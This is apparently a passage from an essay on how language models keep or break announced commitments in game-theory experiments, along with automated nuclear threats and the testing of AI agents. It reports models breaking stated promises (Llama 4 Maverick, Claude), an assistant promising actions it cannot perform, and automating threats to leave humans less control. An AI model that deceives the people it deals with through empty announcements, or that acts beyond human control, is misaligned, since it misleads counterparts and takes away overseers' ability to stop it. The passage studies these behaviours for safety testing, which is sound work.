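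Breaking a promise did not always hurt the other players. In the restaurant game, everyone gains if all order cheap meals, but each diner is tempted to order an expensive one because the bill is shared. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, kept announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, so its group did better than GPT-5.2's. Repeating a game sometimes made models more honest. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. This partly supports Schelling's advice to divide a promise into small steps, although GPT-5.2 showed no such improvement in the same game.

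When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. As a result, gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies another problem, in which an agent promises something it has no means of doing. For example, an assistant that cannot start a conversation makes such a promise if it offers to report back tomorrow.

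None of these announcements was a commitment in Schelling's sense, because breaking them carried no penalty beyond the game's ordinary payoffs. The experiments test whether models do what they announced when nothing binds them to it, but not whether a model would make itself unable to back down if it could, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. The worry about commitment races is based on that possibility.

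### Threats that a machine carries out

A government could also use a machine to make its own threats believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in survey experiments with human participants. Payne cites the experiments as evidence that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave humans less control. Automating a threat is a commitment in Schelling's sense, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

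Suppose an attack would hurt a rival four times as much as defiance would benefit it. By Schelling's formula, the threat of attack works only if the rival thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that it will be carried out. The rival would defy a human leader it thought 10 per cent likely to carry out the threat, but comply with a machine it thought 90 per cent likely to do so. But if the machine also has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, both countries face that risk even when the rival complies.

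Survey answers cannot show that a government would give way in a real crisis. The rival would also have to believe that the system was automatic and that nobody could switch it off, and it could not check either claim.

### From these models to future agents

Models change too quickly for these results to predict the behaviour of later ones. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate of good outcomes in *GT-HarmBench* rose from 44 to 59 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and fell from 55 to 31 per cent in the stag hunt. More capable models did not consistently do better or worse, so future agents may not become better at cooperating simply because they reason better.

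How researchers present a problem can matter as much as which model they test. When *GT-HarmBench* removed the story from its Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models made the selfish choice about 91 per cent of the time. An agent working for a company or ministry would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that each such system needs separate testing.

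The experiments can show that good behaviour in one setting does not guarantee good behaviour in another. GPT-5.2 looked harmless in Payne's open-ended games, and a safety test that used only those games would have missed how it behaved under a deadline. Testers also need to try the combinations of models that will interact in practice, because an agent that keeps its promises among copies of itself may lose badly to one that treats promises as non-binding.
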